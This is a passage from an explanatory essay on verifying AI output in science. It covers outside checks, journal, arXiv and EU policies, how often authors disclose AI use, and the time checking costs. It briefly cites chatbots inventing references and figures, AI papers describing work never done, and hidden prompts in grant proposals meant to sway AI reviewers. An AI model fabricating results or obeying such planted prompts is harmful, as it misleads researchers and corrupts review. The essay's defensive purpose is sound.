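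Conformal abstention suits repetitive work, such as extracting the sample size from thousands of similar papers, because researchers can mark several hundred answers and expect the rest to be alike. This reliance on marked answers is a serious limit in science, because original research deals with open questions, for which no marked answers exist.

### Tests outside the model

An outside test relies on something other than a model's judgement, such as a database, a logical calculus or new data. In *Enjeux éthiques de l'Intelligence Artificielle générative pour la recherche scientifique*, Raja Chatila says users should look up and read the references, judge facts for themselves, and test or verify programs. The tests below are ordered by how much of a claim each one settles, from most to least.

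| Test | What a pass establishes | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | The theorem follows from its assumptions | A proof of the wrong statement |
| Replication | A similar result appears in new data | A bias that both studies share |
| Reading the cited passage | The source supports the claim | A mistake in the source |
| Rerunning code | The code and data give the reported number | A wrong analysis that gives the same number every time |
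| Resolving references | The cited work exists | A real paper that doesn't support the claim |

A formal proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a precise logical language. People can then skip the proof, but they still have to read the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtracting 5 from 3 within the natural numbers gives 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what its author intended. A theorem can also rest on an assumption that is never true, which makes it correct but means it never applies. Some of the computer-checked proofs that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra produced in geometric analysis assumed certain geometric facts, which someone still has to confirm.

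Replication is the only one of these tests that collects new evidence about the world. It guards against chance results, but not against a flaw that both studies share. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, two studies that ignore smoking will both link coffee to lung cancer. An AI agent that repeats another agent's analysis on the same data hasn't replicated the finding in this sense, and it may make the same choices as the first agent.

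Reading the cited passage would have exposed the invented 27% in Claude's summary of Illingworth's paper. It would not have helped with the AI Overview about microscopic bees, since the April Fool's story did describe them. It can also miss selective citation, because a passage may support the claim while ten other studies contradict it.

Rerunning code catches numbers that no analysis produced, including those in AI-written papers that describe work the system never did, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the analysis itself. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients with an average age of 50, but the ages of 10 are missing and the file records them as 999. Code that doesn't exclude these entries will report an average age of about 59.5 on every run. To find the mistake, someone has to read the code or test it on data where the right answer is known.

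Checking that references exist establishes less than the other checks, but it takes so little effort that there is little excuse for skipping it. Some tools already do it automatically. Aaron Tay, of Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. He found that these tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining problems were small errors in details such as names and dates, and real papers cited for claims they don't support. A laboratory that switches to such a tool will have few invented references to find, but will still need someone to read the cited passages.

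### What journals, preprint servers and funders require

Most rules on AI in science focus more on disclosure and responsibility than on checking AI output. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations guide many medical journals, expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose any AI use at submission and describe it in the cover letter and the paper. A chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Authors should carefully review and edit AI output, and they may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Hiding AI use can count as misconduct.

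ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* extends these principles to reviewers and editors. They should disclose which tools they used and why, and should not upload a manuscript to a system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree.

He and Bu (2025) report in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, has also excluded AI from authorship and required disclosure of its use since 2023. The journal *Science* permits AI help with writing if authors disclose it. Of the 5,114 leading journals that He and Bu examined in January 2025, 3,556 required disclosure and only 27 banned AI outright. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

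Journals agree less about what authors may use AI for. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covers 100 journals, of which 84 mention AI. None of the 84 allows AI as an author, and 79 require disclosure. But 22 allow authors to generate content with AI, 38 forbid it and 24 don't mention it.

JAMA and its sister journals now rely partly on bans on some uses of AI. RheumNow, a medical news site, reports that their updated guidance requires disclosure in the acknowledgments and forbids reviewers to enter manuscripts into outside AI tools. JournalMetrics, a commercial blog, lists four prohibited areas: peer review, material that would amount to fabricated data, non-existent references and opinion writing. It argues that disclosure can't repair the harm in these cases, which is persuasive for invented references, because knowing which chatbot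 invented a reference doesn't help the reader.

The largest preprint server, arXiv, publishes papers before peer review. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. According to 404 Media, this evidence can be an invented reference or a leftover remark from the chatbot, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. In his post, reproduced by FlowingData (2026), Dietterich wrote that every author is fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they produced them.

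arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that an algorithm looks for suspect papers and that readers can file complaints. After the year is up, authors can ask for reinstatement, but some must first submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv lifts all restrictions. For collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv would leave the main penalty to the collaboration instead of suspending everyone.

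The ban is easy to justify because it targets only blatant cases, but this also limits what it can achieve. An author can avoid it by deleting the chatbot's remarks and confirming that each reference exists, even if the paper has other faults. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate that nearly four in five invented references passed arXiv's moderation, which lends some support to that doubt, although their data end before the ban.

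The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are not binding but are more specific about checking than most journal rules. Under the guidelines, researchers should check every reference and the content of every citation and summary. They should also cross-check AI-driven data analysis and take into account that the same prompt can produce different output. They need to disclose only substantial use, which includes interpreting data, reviewing literature and developing hypotheses, but not basic editing. They should avoid substantial use in peer review and in judging grant proposals.

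The same document advises funders, including those outside the Commission. Applicants should declare substantial use of AI in preparing a proposal and explain its role in the planned research. Funders may use AI for internal processes but not to evaluate a project's scientific content. They should also watch for hidden prompts, instructions that a human reader can't see but might lead an AI system to rate a proposal more highly.

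| | Disclosure | Responsibility | Checking | Is compliance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | All use, in the cover letter and the paper | Human authors | Review and edit AI output | Disclosure only, in studies of some journals |
| arXiv's penalty | Not the ground for a ban | Every author | Ban for clear evidence of unchecked output | arXiv looks for violations |
| European Commission, for researchers | Substantial use | The researcher | All references, citations and summaries | No |
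| European Commission, for funders | Applicants declare substantial use | The funder, for its own use | Safeguards against hidden prompts | No |

Research institutions also set their own rules. *Usages des outils d'Intelligence Artificielle générative dans le domaine de la recherche* (Blitz Frayret, Jaligot and Orsini, 2024), from the French agricultural research centre CIRAD, treats undeclared AI use in research as a breach of scientific integrity. Guidance from the University of Edinburgh makes users responsible for verifying facts and sources, which is sound. It also recommends questioning suspicious output in follow-up prompts and lowering the temperature. Both are weak safeguards, because models often abandon right answers or defend wrong ones when questioned, and a lower temperature mainly makes a model give the same answer more often, whether or not it is right.

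### Whether authors comply

Researchers have measured compliance with disclosure rules several times, and the rates in medicine are very low. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts. The publisher had made disclosure mandatory in April 2024, according to an abstract of the study, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. At JAMA's journals, the rate was about 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts, according to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

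Earlier studies estimated that 28% to 76% of researchers used AI. If the same shares applied to these manuscripts, only between one in five and one in thirteen of the BMJ authors who used AI disclosed it. This probably understates the disclosure rate, because a researcher who uses AI at work hasn't necessarily used it for a particular paper.

Studies of published papers avoid this problem by looking for AI text directly, but detectors are unreliable. For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in JAMA Network Open. It flagged 195, only six of which disclosed AI help with the writing. But in the months before chatbots were common, the detector also flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles. If its false-positive rate averaged 1%, more than a third of the 195 would be false alarms.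 It also missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI help. The trend is more convincing than the total, since the flagged share reached 11.3% in March 2025, far above the earlier level.

He and Bu found disclosures of AI use in only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, although the disclosure rate was rising. AI-assisted writing grew about equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. They looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, so they would have missed any made only in a cover letter. They also couldn't distinguish permitted language polishing from generated text. Neither limitation seems large enough to explain the gap between AI use and disclosure, which they estimated at about 40 to 1 in early 2025.

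Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosures in 40% of papers accepted at the EMNLP 2025 conference and 64% of papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. High disclosure rates are therefore achievable, at least in a field where people are comfortable with AI.

The disclosures often leave out what readers most want to know. In a survey of 109 computer scientists, respondents thought disclosure most necessary when AI generated data, theories or hypotheses, and when people supervised it loosely, but authors mostly disclosed polishing text and editing code. Respondents also expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors didn't do so in 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones. The rules may partly explain these omissions, since none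 of the four major computing societies specifies what a disclosure should contain.

Authors also have a reason not to disclose AI help. The Commission's guidelines cite research suggesting that readers may rate a text's quality lower if its authors disclose such help. Authors therefore risk a worse review by disclosing it, and will rarely face any consequence if they don't.

All these studies count disclosures, which are poor evidence that authors checked the AI's output, since an author can do either without the other. Audits of invented references come closest to measuring whether authors check, but they cover only the easiest check, which is confirming that a cited work exists. Journals could learn more by picking a few dozen claims at random from accepted papers and having someone read the cited passages to see whether they support the claims.

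### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The strongest practical objection to all this supervision is that it takes as long as doing the work without AI. Whether that is true depends mostly on how long it takes to check the task compared with doing it. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Writing the prompt takes 5 minutes, checking takes *c* minutes, and 15% of the results are so bad that the scientist has to start again by hand. The average time with AI is

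5 + *c* + 0.15 × 60 = 14 + *c* minutes

AI then saves time if checking takes less than 46 minutes. It saves 26 minutes if checking takes 20 minutes, and wastes 9 if checking takes 55.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Formal proofs are similar, because software checks the proof and a person has to read little more than the theorem. The same is true of programs that come with good tests, and of candidate drugs that a laboratory would test anyway. An author can also usually judge each suspected error in a draft quickly, provided there aren't too many false alarms. However, someone may first have to write the tests or state the theorem precisely.

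AI saves little time on most literature reviews if a scientist checks its work properly. If an AI-written review cites 100 papers and it takes 10 minutes to find and read the relevant passage in each, checking the review takes nearly 17 hours. A scientist writing it unaided would also have to read the papers, so AI saves little more than the drafting time. It can save more if the scientist uses it only to find papers and then reads them. Checking a summary for omissions is just as slow, because the reviewer has to read the whole original. AI may save even less time on interpreting results, since judging an interpretation takes much the same thought as producing one.

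Data analysis falls in between. Rerunning the code takes minutes, but only someone who understands both the data and the question can judge whether the analysis is the right one. That person can often read the code for a routine analysis faster than they could write it. But if the analysis is unusual, they may have to work it out themselves before they can tell whether the AI's version is right, in which case the AI saves them only the typing.

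A scientist can save time by concentrating on the claims where an error would do the most harm. A wrong suggestion in a brainstorming session wastes a few minutes, while a wrong dose in a trial protocol could injure someone. In the report with 1,000 claims, perhaps 100 support the conclusions. Reading the sources for those 100 and sampling the rest would take far less time than checking everything, and most of the remaining errors would be in claims where they do less harm.

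Authors who do no checking leave that work to other people. Submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years and its moderators are struggling to keep up, according to Gault (2026). Many of the moderators are volunteers. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions a month, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), citing Nature. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the limit has sharpened a debate about how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality AI output. The limit is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge a paper's quality, but for the same reason it treats careful and careless authors alike. It will reduce the moderators' workload but give authors no new reason to check the two papers they can still submit each month.
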